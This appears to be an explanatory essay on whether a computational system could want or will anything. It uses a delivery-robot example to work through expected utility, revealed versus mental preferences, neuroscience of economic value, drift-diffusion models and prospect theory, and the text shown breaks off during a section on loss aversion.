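# Could a computational system have a will, or does cost-benefit calculation leave out what it is to want something?

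## The question and its basic terms

A computational system works by applying rules to numbers or symbols, as every digital computer does. Whether such a system could have a will depends largely on what choosing is. One view, the cost-benefit account, holds that choosing deliberately means estimating the value of each option and taking the best one, so a machine that does this chooses much as people do. Opponents think the account leaves something out, but they disagree about what is missing. Suggestions include feeling, goals of one's own, commitment to a plan, and the power to reject one's own desires.

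A delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a house and can go through the park or along the main road. Its program gives on-time delivery a benefit of 10 points. Through the park, the robot has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, at a cost of 3 points in battery and wear. Along the main road, the chance is 80 per cent and the cost is 1 point. The program multiplies the benefit by the chance and subtracts the cost, which gives 6 for the park (9 minus 3) and 7 for the main road (8 minus 1), so the robot takes the main road.

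In some sense the robot has made a choice, because it compared two options and would have chosen the other if the numbers had been different. It is much less clear that it wants to deliver the parcel, or that it wants anything.

### The case for choice as calculation

McCall (2020) wrote in *Decision* that only humans, or at most humans and the higher animals, can deliberate, weigh courses of action and then settle on one. A defender of the cost-benefit account can accept this description of deliberation but deny that it requires anything beyond calculation. A robot that calculates costs and benefits also weighs courses of action and settles on one.

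Talbott (1995), in *And the Word Became Mechanical*, quotes a very simple proposal for giving computers free will, made by a contributor to an online forum on artificial intelligence. One part of the program lists the possible courses of action. Another predicts the outcome of each and estimates its utility, a number that represents how strongly the system prefers that outcome. A third tosses a coin if two options tie. Feedback from the world is then used to improve the predictions and revise the values. Talbott found the proposal absurd.

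The account behind the recipe still explains a good deal. The robot took the main road because that route saves 2 points of battery and wear, while its lower chance of arriving on time loses only 1. A human courier might give a similar reason. The same calculation shows how the robot weighs battery and wear against arriving on time. The account also explains changes of mind. Suppose that, before the robot leaves, a traffic report cuts the chance of arriving on time by the main road from 80 to 60 per cent. The main road now scores 5 and the park still scores 6, so the robot goes through the park. Its goal is the same and only an estimate has changed, as when a person hears about a traffic jam and takes another road.

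Much of this explanation's appeal is that it doesn't need a separate faculty, the will, that reviews the reasons and makes the decision. Economists and decision theorists have a more exact version, in which a chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility (the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability), but the robot's arithmetic is enough to show the idea.

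### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected this picture. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions, and he was shocked by how seriously people took it. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of Weizenbaum's 1976 book of the same name, reports that he distinguished deciding from choosing. On his account, deciding is a computation that programmers could eventually write. Choosing comes from judgment, which takes in things that have no mathematical form, such as emotions. In these terms, the robot decides to take the main road but does not choose to.

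Part of Weizenbaum's argument concerned how a computer reaches its result. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes him denying that "judgment" is the proper word for what computers do, because their decisions come from logic alone and a logical process of this kind "could have only one outcome". With the scores at 6 and 7, the robot could indeed only have taken the main road. But this cannot be all he meant, because a coin toss has two possible outcomes and involves no judgment, and he himself remarked that computers can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than any person can.

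Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, traces Weizenbaum's contrast to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that government policy-makers "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum had also read Max Horkheimer, a German social philosopher who distinguished two uses of reason. As *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* explains, people use what Horkheimer called subjective reason to find good means to purposes they more or less take for granted, and objective reason to reflect on the purposes themselves and ask which preferences one ought to have. The delivery robot's scoring concerns only means, because no step in its program evaluates whether the parcel ought to go to that house or whether delivering parcels is worth doing.

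In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no way to put a limit, in principle, on how intelligent a computer could become. He held that its intelligence must still stay alien to some range of human affairs, because a computer gets its knowledge of the world through a different history from a human being's. In his book he wrote, "Computers and men are not species of the same genus" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*). John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed the book and took one of its main points to be that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans, and Weizenbaum answered that he had written the opposite.

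Much of the book is also about what people should hand over to machines. Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct, but he objected that they would rest on grounds no human being should accept. *Judging Computation* accordingly treats the limits of computation as ethical and social rather than technical. The distinction is therefore only partly helpful here, because someone could agree that no court should leave its verdicts to a program and still have no opinion on whether the program wants anything.

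### Agent, desire, intention, will

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and agency is the capacity to do so. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue that agency comes in many degrees and kinds, and they describe it by seven capacities:

- representing the environment, one's own state and the behaviours available
- having or acquiring goals, and directing resources at them
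- assigning expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or by other criteria
- planning and self-monitoring
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

On their account, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up is a low-grade agent. So is a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand in a current is not an agent, even if it follows the same path as the larva. The delivery robot has most of the seven capacities to some extent, and it would also have the capacity to learn if it corrected its estimates after each trip. But its goal came from outside. Chai and Railton note that humans still set most of the goals of AI systems, as a passenger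 does when she gives a driverless car its destination.

The robot is an agent in this sense, but that does not settle whether it has desires. A desire is the state of wanting something to be so. In Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, quotes the philosopher Tim Schroeder's comparison of a belief to a declarative sentence, which is true if the world matches it, and a desire to an imperative, which someone satisfies by changing the world to match. If Anna believes that her parcel is on the doorstep when it is still at the depot, she is mistaken. If she only wants it to be on the doorstep, she has made no mistake, and the parcel has to move for her desire to be satisfied. The comparison covers the function of a desire but not what the state consists in, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a tendency to act, a feeling, or something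 else.

An intention, unlike a desire, is a settled commitment to do something. Anna may want both to go swimming this afternoon and to finish her tax return, but once she has settled on the tax return, she intends to do only that.

Will, here, goes beyond wanting to include the capacity to decide what to do, to stick to that decision despite temptation, and to endorse or reject one's own desires. A smoker who resolves to quit, gets through the evening without a cigarette, and wishes the craving would go away does all three. Whether anyone's will is free is a separate question.

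### Three complaints about the cost-benefit account

Critics of the account often say simply that it leaves something out, and this can mean three quite different things.

They may mean that the formula mispredicts what people do. People do not seem to put everything that matters to them on a single scale. In *Making Decisions*, a citizen is choosing between a country house with spacious rooms and a mountain view and a more expensive apartment that is closer to work and in a friendlier neighbourhood. He asks how anyone could measure situations that differ in so many ways. He could score each home by how far it would help or hinder his goals, but he replies that he would then have to measure his feelings about the goals. Next Big Idea Club's *Choose Wisely* makes the same complaint about choosing a job, and argues that it is preposterous to attach numbers to salary, colleagues, location and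 interesting work and let a spreadsheet pick.

*Choose Wisely* is about how a rational person ought to decide, not how people do decide. People's choices might follow a formula even if they are unaware of any numbers. To find out, researchers have to give people real options and compare their choices with what the formula predicts. Where the formula fails, someone can look for a better one and write a program that uses it. For example, if human couriers stick to a familiar road when its score is slightly lower, a programmer can make the robot do that too.

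A different complaint is that the account omits a working part of the mind, such as intention or self-control. *Rational Powers in Action II*, which presents the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of rationality, uses the example of making a cake, which means pursuing an end through a series of actions. The criticism is that decision theory covers momentary states, such as a preference (a ranking of one option above another) and the choice that follows from it, but not how that choice connects with the actions that carry it out.

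The robot is an example of why this could matter in practice. Suppose that new traffic reports arrive every minute and the main road's score swings between 5 and 7, while the park's stays at 6. A robot that only recalculates will turn round every minute and may never reach the house. A person who had settled on a route would usually keep walking. The programmer can fix this by making the robot keep to its route unless another one scores at least 2 points higher. Whether such a rule amounts to an intention is debatable, but if it doesn't, the programmer can add more. It seems the programmer could also add Horkheimer's reflection on ends. Chai and Railton point out that nothing in the general idea of agency requires goals to come from outside, and that people and other natural agents revise their final goals as well as their plans. A program could have a component that does some of this.

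Suppose engineers build a delivery robot that takes the routes a human courier would take, keeps to its plans, resists distractions and reviews its goals from time to time. A critic may still say that nothing in it wants the parcel delivered. The critic is objecting that an account of choice could describe every working part and still leave out wanting.

Hill comes close to this position. She denies that AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, wants to win, and says that a neural network's code only raises or lowers certain numbers after a comparison. She then goes through the parts of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, made up of symbols, internal states and rules for moving between them. She finds many ways to write down a goal in one, but none that shows where the goal came from. She ends by asking whether anyone can say what it is about wanting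 that eludes computation, and leaves the question open. Part of her difficulty is about where goals come from, which is a separate question, since one can ask where a person's desire came from without doubting that it is a desire.

Talbott supports the same suspicion with a point from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. If the delivery robot's programmers rename its goal G0034, it will drive exactly as before, so the original name is not evidence that the robot wants anything. Renaming the goal does not show that the robot wants nothing either, because giving part of a person's brain a meaningless label would not change what the person wants.

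Engineers could, in principle, address the complaints about prediction and missing parts by writing a better program, but this may not address the complaint about wanting itself. Anything they add will be another part that performs a function, and the critic claims that a system could perform every such function without wanting anything.

Whether that is possible depends on functionalism, the disputed view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, worry and keeping weight off an injured leg, and it could occur in silicon as well as in nerve tissue. A functionalist about desire will say that once the parts work together in the right way, nothing has been left out. On this view, if the robot still seems not to want anything,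 it lacks some part that the engineers have not yet found.

Critics of functionalism often appeal to phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when a person tastes coffee but presumably not when a thermostat registers 20 degrees. Chai and Railton distinguish this from access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide thought and action. They see the beginnings of access consciousness in AI systems that build models of themselves. They find little reason at present to think that AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, though they add that very little is understood about it. Even if they are right, the robot might still want things, because some philosophers hold that a desire need not involve any experience.

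## Choice as a calculation of costs and benefits

Suppose the delivery robot now has a choice of two routes. The slow route is safe and always scores 5 points. The fast route has a 90 per cent chance of an easy trip, which scores 10 points, and a 10 per cent chance of a collision, which loses 30. An easy trip is much more likely, but one collision would cancel the gains from three easy trips, so the robot has to take the risk into account without treating a collision as certain.

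It does this by comparing the expected utilities of the two routes. For an option a with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, which have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(a) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + …

The fast route scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. The slow route scores 5, so the robot takes the fast one. It would switch if the chance of a collision rose above 12.5 per cent, the point at which both routes score 5.

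Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis traces the idea that people choose by calculating costs and benefits to the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham suggested that a person computes the subjective value of each offer from factors such as its quality, cost and probability, and then compares the values.

### Deriving utilities from preferences

Programmers typed in the robot's utilities, but a defender of the account has to explain where a person's would come from. In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences. They considered a chooser who ranks options, including gambles with known probabilities, and set four conditions, or axioms, on the ranking.

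Completeness requires that, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The citizen in *Making Decisions* found no common measure for a country house and a city apartment. If he cannot rank the two homes, even as equal, his preferences are incomplete.

Transitivity requires that a diner who prefers lobster to steak, and steak to salmon, also prefer lobster to salmon. In *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (Harvard University, 2007), the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa calls transitivity the hallmark of rational economic choice.

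Continuity requires that when a chooser ranks three outcomes from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to the chooser as the middle one. The three outcomes might be an easy fast trip, a slow trip and a collision. The chooser therefore cannot treat any outcome as so terrible that no chance of it is small enough to accept. If the engineers forbid the robot to run any risk of hitting a pedestrian, its preferences break this axiom.

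Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each becomes part of an otherwise identical gamble. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the customer will cancel the order before the robot leaves. If the robot prefers the fast route to the slow one, it must also prefer planning for the fast route now, because the two plans have the same outcome if the customer cancels. People often break this axiom in experiments.

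Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a chooser's preferences obey all four axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, called a utility, so that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks options by expected utility obeys the axioms.

The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The chooser considers any outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the probability of winning that gamble is the outcome's utility. For the robot, an easy fast trip has a utility of 1 and a collision has a utility of 0. The robot is indifferent between the slow route and a gamble with an 87.5 per cent chance of an easy fast trip, so the slow route has a utility of 0.875. The fast route has a 90 per cent chance of an easy trip and so a utility of 0.9, and the robot takes it, as before.

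These numbers differ from the programmers' 10, −30 and 5, but they always lead to the same choice. (Each new number is the old one plus 30, divided by 40.) On the programmers' scale, an easy trip is worth twice as much as a slow one, but on the new scale it is worth only about 14 per cent more. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that infinitely many utility functions fit the same choices, and that most economists would consider it meaningless to claim that one situation has twice the utility of another.

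### Two robots that make the same choices

The theorem does not show that a chooser represents utilities internally. A second robot could run on a single rule: take the fast route if the chance of a collision is below 12.5 per cent, and the slow route otherwise. It would store no utilities and multiply nothing, yet on these two routes it would always do what the calculating robot does, so the same utility function would describe both.

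For the rule-following robot, the utility function is an as-if description, meaning that it predicts the robot's behaviour without implying that the robot contains the states it refers to. Someone who saw only which roads the robots took could not tell which of them was calculating. They would differ if the engineers raised the penalty for a collision from 30 points to 50. The engineers would change one number in the calculating robot, and it would work out that it should now switch at about 8 per cent. For the rule-following robot, they would have to calculate the new threshold themselves and rewrite the rule.

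Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret a person's utilities. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. This raises the question of what a preference is.

### Preference as a pattern in choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without appealing to the satisfaction they get from it. Revealed preference theory grew out of this proposal. On its usual interpretation, "Anna prefers coffee to tea" means only that she takes coffee, or would take it, when she can have either. Her preference is a pattern in her choices, and her utilities are a convenient way to write that pattern down. Dietrich and List discuss an especially strict version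 by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who called their programme "mindless economics". For Gul and Pesendorfer, two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory, so economists would have no reason to distinguish between the two robots.

If this is all a preference is, both robots have preferences in the same sense that Anna does. But then we cannot tell whether a machine wants anything just by knowing that it has preferences.

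There are good reasons to think that ordinary preferences are more than what choices reveal. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) uses the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. In a trivial sense, he has revealed that he would rather riot than not. But he may be perfectly happy with the government and have joined because he thought it dangerous to stay out.

Amartya Sen complained in "Rational Fools" (1977) that economists used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. He pointed out that people sometimes act from commitment, against what they expect to be best for themselves. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions might choose with perfect consistency and still be "a bit of a fool".

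Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, takes a preference to be an agent's judgment that one option is better than another, given everything she considers relevant. He argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Anna, for example, may prefer swimming but go running because she wrongly thinks the pool is closed. He also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election.

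*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts part of the objection about beliefs. Thoma concedes that economists have to describe the options as the chooser sees them, so they should model Anna as choosing between running and staying at home. This brings in a mental state, but only to specify the options, and Thoma holds that preference can still be understood in terms of choice. The concession seems reasonable, though it means that nobody can infer Anna's preferences from her behaviour alone.

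Revealed preference theory may also be circular. If "Anna prefers coffee" means that she chooses coffee, her preference can hardly be the reason she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain an event by unifying, which means showing how the event fits into a wider pattern. The economist Ian Little made a similar point in 1949 when he compared the theory to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though surveyors made it only from the terrain. This kind of explanation is real but limited, because it helps to predict what Anna will order tomorrow without giving her reason for ordering it.

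### Preference as a state of mind

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real states of the chooser, without assuming that economists should care about anything beyond choice. They argue that the best theories of economic choice all contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that the things their best theories posit are real, as physicists do with quarks, which nobody can see directly. If economics is a normal science, economists should do the same with preferences.

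The rule-following robot is a problem for this argument, because a theory that gives the robot a utility function predicts its choices perfectly, yet nothing inside the robot resembles that function. Dietrich and List could reply that mental states exist at a higher level than the mechanism. In their example, a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. It is far easier to predict what the cat will do from its belief that there is food in the kitchen and its desire to eat than from its nerve cells, and the explanation is easy to adjust if the food moves to the living room. The robot's rule might likewise count as a preference for avoiding collisions, because it steers the robot away from them.

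That reply relies on functionalism or something close to it. Dietrich and List need only a weaker version, in which playing the right role is a sign of a mental state but may not be all there is to it. They explicitly set aside what it feels like to have a preference. A critic who thinks wanting involves feeling could therefore accept their whole argument about economics and still deny that the robot wants to arrive.

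### A utility function for anything

Thoma (2021) uses her own breakfast as an example in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. Each time, she would have made the same choice even if that drink had been slightly less convenient, so she is not indifferent. If the outcomes are described only as "coffee" and "tea", she prefers each drink to the other, and no utility function fits her preferences.

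Her flatmate knows that she prefers the taste of coffee, but that on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to keep her nerves down. He can make her choices consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail, distinguishing tea before an important meeting from tea on an ordinary day. To cover further mornings, he may have to include the quality of the tea, how much milk is left, whether she is in a hurry, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is present.

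The mathematics places no limit on how finely outcomes can be described. A robot with a broken steering motor might spend all day driving in circles round a car park. A theorist could describe its outcomes as "turning left at 10.01", "turning left at 10.02" and so on, then assign a utility of 1 to everything it did and 0 to everything else it might have done. By this measure, the broken robot maximises its utility. The same method works for any behaviour, because once the descriptions include the exact time, the robot never faces the same options twice and so its choices can never be inconsistent.

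A utility function that fits past behaviour is therefore not evidence of wanting, or even of choosing. It becomes informative when the observer decides in advance how to describe the outcomes and then uses a few numbers to predict new choices. The working delivery robot passes this test, because an observer can use the numbers 10, −30 and 5 to predict its route for any chance of a collision. The numbers for the broken robot take up as much space as a record of its movements and don't help predict what it will do at 10.03. The same test applies to the utility functions that researchers fit to the answers of language models.

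Even a theory that correctly predicts someone's choices may not identify the reasons for them. Dietrich and List discuss Sen's example of a polite dinner guest who, at home, would take the largest apple. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. If the large one is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples by size gives both results. His choices could be explained by a complicated preference about not taking the largest apple on the plate, a rule of politeness, or a wish for the other guests to think well of him. Dietrich and List recommend looking for further evidence, such as what he says about his reasons and what he does in other situations.

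Thoma draws a different lesson from detailed descriptions. People explain their actions by simple attitudes, such as wanting to stay calm. It is often implausible that they also have a separate attitude towards tea of a certain quality, on the morning of a meeting, with enough milk left for the flatmate. She would treat the detailed preferences as descriptions of choices and use them to infer the simple desires behind those choices. One theory could then cover habit, impulse and careful thought, and even the choices of rats and pigeons, without assuming that all of them work in the same way. Hausman replies that a modeller needs only as much detail as the case demands, and that choices are no more finely divided than states of mind. He seems right that the need for detail does not by itself favour either side. But Thoma's point matters for machines, because a model may fit a machine's choices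 well without identifying anything the machine wants.

### Looking for values in the brain

An engineer can tell which robot calculates by reading its program. Neuroscientists have tried something similar with animals. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts.

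A monkey that prefers juice A to juice B will still choose B if there is enough of it, so the experimenters could work out the relative value of the two juices from its choices. In one session, a unit of A was worth 2.4 units of B to the monkey, so it should usually choose one unit of A over two of B, but three units of B over one of A.

Some neurons responded to the value of one of the offered juices. Others responded to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third group responded only to which juice it chose, regardless of the amount. In the session with the exchange rate of 2.4, one chosen-value neuron was least active when the monkey took one unit of A or two of B, and more active when it took two of A or four of B. Neither flavour nor volume alone could explain this, since the neuron responded similarly to different juices in different amounts. The offers differed in kind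 and amount but not in probability, so the result bears on how the brain compares values, but not on whether it multiplies them by probabilities as in the expected-utility formula.

In later work, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that some neurons respond in the same way to an item whatever the alternative is. In Harvard University's menu example, such a neuron would respond the same way to steak whether the other dish was salmon or lobster. This would help to keep preferences transitive. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the neurons' firing rate rises in a straight line with the value on offer, but less steeply when the range of offers is wider. If the range doubles, each extra unit of juice adds half as much firing. The animals' preferences stay the same, so something further along in the circuit must correct for the change.

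Other researchers have asked whether very different goods can be valued on one scale, which the citizen choosing between two homes thought impossible. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews evidence that the same brain regions respond to the value of money, smells, food, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one experiment, activity in part of the orbitofrontal region tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. The paper questions whether this amounts to a common currency of value.

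A neuron's activity might rise and fall with value without affecting the choice, so experimenters have also interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments as showing that the offer values there are causally linked to choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to switch off a corresponding area in mice. The exchange rates between juices then changed erratically, and the animals' choices became more variable.

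Other results are less favourable. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switching off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not change choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damage to the region has had conflicting effects and that several other regions also carry value signals. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, observe that animals do not need the region for simple choices between options whose value they have directly experienced. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict many things, including value.

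Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and suggest that the brain may not represent economic value at all. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value as experimenters estimate it from choices, but this correlation does not show that the neurons encode value. A better offer also attracts more attention, for example, so a neuron that responded only to attention would look like a value neuron in many experiments. Hayden and Niv propose that animals could learn directly which action to take in which situation, without first giving each option a number. Such an animal would resemble the rule-following robot, and its choices could still fit a utility function.

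Their objection is strongest against the recordings. The stimulation experiments and the work on mice are harder to dismiss, because they show that activity in the region affects which juice an animal takes. But an intervention could change choices by disturbing the animal's attention or its understanding of the task. The evidence makes it plausible that brains compare something like values in some choices, but it is far from showing that they compute expected utilities whenever they choose.

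### Hesitation and error

The expected-utility formula gives the same answer every time and does not predict how long a choice takes. People hesitate over close decisions and sometimes pick the option they like less. The drift-diffusion model can account for both. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced it in 1978 to explain performance in memory tasks, and researchers later applied it to choices between goods.

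Suppose Anna is choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar. The model keeps a running total of evidence, x, which starts at 0. Evidence for the apple pushes the total up and evidence for the chocolate pushes it down. When the total reaches an upper threshold, a, she takes the apple, and when it reaches −a she takes the chocolate. Over each very short time dt, the total changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

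The drift, v, is the average push towards the apple per second. The term dW is a random step that averages zero, and s sets how large the random steps are. In the simplest version for choices between goods, the drift is proportional to the difference in value between the two options. The probability that Anna takes the apple is then

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

and the average time she needs is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), where tanh is a standard function that climbs from 0 towards 1.

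Say that the apple is worth 6 to Anna and the chocolate 5, and that each point of difference adds 0.5 to the drift. With a threshold of 1 and noise of 1, the exponent is −2 × 1 × 0.5, or −1, and the probability comes to 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. She takes the chocolate about 27 times in 100, even though she values it less, and on average she needs 0.92 seconds to decide. The same formulas give these results for other cases:

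| Difference in value | Threshold | Chance of taking the apple | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.60 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 seconds |

When the options are close in value, Anna is slower and less consistent. An expected-utility maximiser would take the apple every time in the last three cases, however small the difference in value. With a higher threshold, Anna makes fewer mistakes but takes longer. Because the model has to fit decision times as well as choices, it is harder to fit to arbitrary data.

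Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found a possible source for the drift. They showed monkeys two pictures in turn, each standing for a certain value. When the second picture appeared, many neurons encoded the difference between the two values. But the equation does not require the brain to first work out each option's total value. Anna might compare the two snacks on sweetness, then on how filling they are, then on price, adding a little evidence after each comparison. The model could fit her behaviour well even if Hayden and Niv are right.

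A programmer could build the same process into the delivery robot. The robot would then hesitate when two routes were nearly equal and occasionally take the worse one. Hesitating could even be useful if its sensors were unreliable, since waiting for more readings averages out their errors. A defender of the cost-benefit account can therefore explain why people hesitate and make mistakes using only calculation and noise. But random noise cannot explain why people who choose between gambles repeatedly depart from expected utility in the same direction.

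## How people choose under risk

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published one of the clearest examples of such a departure. They asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The money was imaginary, but 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a family. Eighty per cent took the certain 3,000. The same people also chose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000.

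Each choice looks sensible by itself, but nobody who maximises expected utility can make both. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. Anyone who takes the certain 3,000 must have

u(3000) > 0.8 × u(4000)

so 3,000 is worth more than 80 per cent as much to them as 4,000. Anyone who prefers the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 must have

0.2 × u(4000) > 0.25 × u(3000)

Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 × u(4000) > u(3000), so the utility of 3,000 is now less than 80 per cent of the utility of 4,000. No utilities can satisfy both conditions, however rich or cautious the chooser is. The shares of the group who made each choice, 80 and 65 per cent, add up to 145 per cent, so at least 45 per cent must have made both.

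The choices break the independence axiom. In a hypothetical game, players have a 75 per cent chance of winning nothing and a 25 per cent chance of reaching a final round, where they choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. At the start, planning to take the 3,000 gives them a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, and planning to gamble gives them a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Independence requires players to prefer the same option at the start as in the final round.

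### Allais's gambles

Kahneman and Tversky built on a 1953 example by the French economist Maurice Allais. In the usual version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. People also choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many prefer the chance of $5 million.

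Choosing the certain $1 million requires u(1m) to be greater than 0.89 × u(1m) + 0.10 × u(5m), which simplifies to 0.11 × u(1m) > 0.10 × u(5m). Preferring a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million requires the opposite inequality. In both cases the chooser can give up one percentage point of the probability of winning something for a chance at a bigger prize. People mind that loss much more when their probability of winning falls from 100 per cent to 99 than when it falls from 11 to 10.

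Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tried a similar problem on 156 money managers at a workshop. The payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day's close. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Sixty-eight per cent took the sure $25,000. The experimenters then removed the $25,000 that both options paid when the index rose by less than 30 points. This change should make no difference to an expected-utility maximiser, but 77 per cent now chose the option that might pay $75,000. Fifty-three per cent of the managers switched from the first option to the second.

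The same pattern was the most common among 98 Stanford students who bet on a football game for small sums, with 46 per cent showing it. One student in ten, picked at random, was paid according to one of their choices. The effect seems to persist even when people have professional experience or a chance of real payment.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, changes the expected-utility formula in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of valuing their total wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight, which depends on the probability but differs from it.

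In the 1992 version, the value of a gain x is

v(x) = x^0.88

and the value of a loss of the same size is −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes each extra pound or dollar count a little less than the one before. The weight that a person gives to a probability p of a gain is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The formula for losses is the same, with 0.69 in place of 0.61. The formula gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

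These formulas yield both of the majority choices from 1979. The scores below take the value of 4,000 as 1:

| Option | Decision weight | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4,000 at 80% | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 3,000 at 25% | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 4,000 at 20% | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The certain 3,000 wins easily because an 80 per cent chance has a weight of only 0.61. The weights for 20 and 25 per cent chances are almost the same, so the larger prize wins in that choice.

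Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students each spend three hours comparing gambles with sums of money for certain. The typical student valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14, well above its average payoff of $5, but valued a 95 per cent chance of $100 at only $78. The pattern reversed for losses. The typical student considered a 95 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $84 for certain, and so would rather gamble than pay $95, the average loss. But the same student would pay $8 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing $100. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern, which is roughly how people behave when they buy lottery tickets and insurance.

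The parameters are medians, and individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, their answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. Like a utility function, prospect theory may therefore be an as-if description, and its fit does not show that anyone raises sums of money to the power of 0.88.

The engineers could give the delivery robot these formulas. With the 1992 parameters, the fast route, which has a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 points, scores about −2.2 and the slow route about 4.1, so the robot would switch to the slow one. The extra arithmetic would make it choose more like a human.

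### How much more losses count

Much of the robot's new caution comes from the factor of 2.25, which represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the typical student would risk losing $100 on a 50-50 bet only if they could win at least $202.

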